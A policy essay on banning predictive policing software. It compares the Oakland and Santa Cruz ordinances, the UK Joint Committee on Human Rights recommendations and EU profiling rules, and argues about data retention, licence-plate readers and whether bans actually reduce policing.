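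The government has instead launched PoliceAI, a national body to help forces adopt AI. It could in principle do some of Liberty's testing, but a body set up to spread AI shouldn't also decide whether to ban it. *AI in policing*, by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, starts from the government's assumption that AI in policing is coming and discusses what would make it trustworthy and good value.

The most official criticism came from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee noted that public bodies already use predictive policing and that British law lacks the bans it recommended. The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator, prior approval for high-risk systems, and bans on some uses.

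The Joint Committee on Human Rights did not name predictive policing in its list of uses to ban. The nearest item in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) is "inappropriate use of profiling", with the details left to a public consultation. The scope of that ban would depend heavily on what counts as "inappropriate". A patrol map might not count as profiling at all, for the same reason that it doesn't under EU law. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), does describe a closely related harm, the use of AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

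The committee was firmer than the European guidelines on one point, stating that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. That would make it harder for a police force to defend a score by saying that an officer looked at it.

The government had two months to respond. In December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. A statutory ban on predictive policing therefore looks unlikely soon, and campaigners may do better to press individual police forces.

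### Would a ban reach newer systems?

Lawmakers wrote the 2020 bans with PredPol in mind, but police now get predictions in other ways. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using licence plate readers and an algorithm to flag vehicles whose routes looked suspicious, then tipping off local police, who pulled the drivers over.

Suppose an Oakland officer gets such a tip. An algorithm has picked out the driver as likely to be connected to a crime, so the system seems to fit Oakland's definition. The city bars its officers from using the information and requires them to destroy it if they didn't ask for it. That is about as much as a city can do, since it can't bind a federal agency. Santa Cruz's ban is less clear. It covers the technology, and mentions information from it only in the clause that excuses accidental receipt, so a city lawyer could argue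 that acting on a tip is allowed.

In both cities, the rule works only if the officer knows where the tip came from. An officer asked to look out for a grey van isn't told what software is behind the request. The better protection is a rule that an outside flag can never be the reason for a stop, and that the officer must record the specific facts that led to it. That rule works whether the flag came from an algorithm, a spreadsheet or a hunch.

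A ban on predictive policing doesn't cover camera networks that only record licence plates, because recording where a car went isn't a forecast. Flock Safety, for example, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and store the images in a database that police can search to find out where a car has been. Residents and councils in many American cities have fought over its contracts, largely from fear that federal immigration agents would get the data. Oakland's ordinance keeps plate readers legal but treats them as surveillance technology that needs an impact report, a policy and council approval. The first draft of New Orleans's ordinance would have banned them, but the council removed that provision.

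If software searches such a database for suspicious routes, as Border Patrol's algorithm does, it is predicting who is likely to be connected to a crime, and Oakland's ban should then apply. But a vendor can add this feature to a product the council approved years ago, without a new contract. A separate Oakland clause helps by requiring new approval before staff use an approved technology for a new purpose. A council that has only a ban on predictive policing would have to notice the update before it could enforce the ban.

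Under European law, whether police may use a tool like this depends on what they already know. In the Commission's example, police suspect two men of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons in online chats. Police may combine plate records with crime maps to investigate them. A system that flagged every driver with an unusual route and predicted from that alone that they were criminals would probably be illegal profiling, unless a security service ran it.

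General-purpose AI makes the definitions harder still. Liberty describes how West Midlands Police were criticised in 2025 after fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv were banned from a match in Birmingham, partly because the intelligence included something a Microsoft AI tool had made up. No one would call that tool predictive policing software, but an officer who asks a chatbot how likely trouble is at Saturday's match is using an algorithm and existing data to forecast crime at a place and time. A ban covers this if it regulates the use, as Oakland's arguably does, but not if it lists only products, so a drafter needs both a list and a general definition.

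### What police say against bans

Police usually argue that they are short of officers and that the software makes the ones they have more effective. In *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022), the mayor of New Orleans called facial recognition a "force multiplying tool". The European Commission argues more mildly that prediction can help forces with scarce resources act before a crime. The best evidence for this is Jabri's finding that patrols in forecast squares reduced serious crime. An abolitionist would object that multiplying the force lets the same officers stop more people.

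Ferguson argued in New Orleans that facial recognition was one tool among several, that police never made an arrest based on it alone, and that eyewitnesses make mistakes too. This argument is fair for any tool whose errors someone checks, but it's weaker for patrol forecasts because nobody checks whether a square needed its patrol. If no crime happens there, the officers may have deterred it, or the patrol may have been unnecessary.

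Ferguson also asked the council to wait until the police had written a policy. Council member Helena Moreno and the bill's sponsor, Jason Williams, replied that the city should ban the technology until a policy existed. I think what happened next supports their view. The police had used facial recognition for years without any policy. After the ban they wrote a long one, the federal court's monitors reviewed it without objection, and the council got quarterly reports. The temporary ban gave the police a reason to do the work that oversight advocates had wanted.

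Not all police chiefs oppose bans, and some, as in Santa Cruz, have given up the software without one. Others may learn little from the forecasts. A chief who says that a ban would lead to deaths should be able to show what the tool has prevented, compared with patrols planned by the department's own analysts.

### Removing the software or shrinking the police

The ordinances in Santa Cruz and Oakland contain nothing about patrol hours, officer numbers or police budgets. If a department in either city had been using a forecast, its officers could have gone back to the hot spots map the day after the ban and kept the same hours and tactics.

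Banning the tool also saves little money. Suppose a city pays $50,000 a year for software and $1.5 million for a ten-officer unit that patrols the forecast squares. Cancelling the software saves about a thirtieth of what the unit costs, and the department can spend that $50,000 on something else unless the council reallocates it.

Not all supporters of bans see this as a failing. ACLU of Northern California's *Banning Dangerous Surveillance Tech is One Step Towards Wider Police Reform* presented the Santa Cruz ban as a beginning. The digital rights group EFF argued that technology is no substitute for community engagement and wider measures to reduce crime. A council can accept these reform arguments and keep every officer. An abolitionist might back the same ordinance because it takes a tool away from the police, but would then call for an end to patrols too.

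A council that wants to shrink policing has to say so in the motion that ends the software. The same motion could cut the patrol hours that depended on the software and move the unit's money to a named service. Because there is evidence that police numbers affect crime, the council has reason to start with part of the city and publish figures on crime reported by victims there and in the rest of the city.

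A ban needs a separate clause on data. Oakland forbids staff to keep the forecasts, which stops an officer from consulting an old list. But the arrests that officers made in forecast squares stay in the ordinary crime records and would skew the next tool or heat map. Deleting all the data would prevent audits like The Markup's, which was possible only because millions of old forecasts had survived. The best arrangement is probably to cut off police access at once, give one copy to an independent archive for research, and tell everyone who was on a list.

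The council should also order a comparison of patrol hours, stops and reported crimes in the old forecast areas before the ban and a year after it. If the hours and stops haven't changed, residents there have gained very little from the ban.
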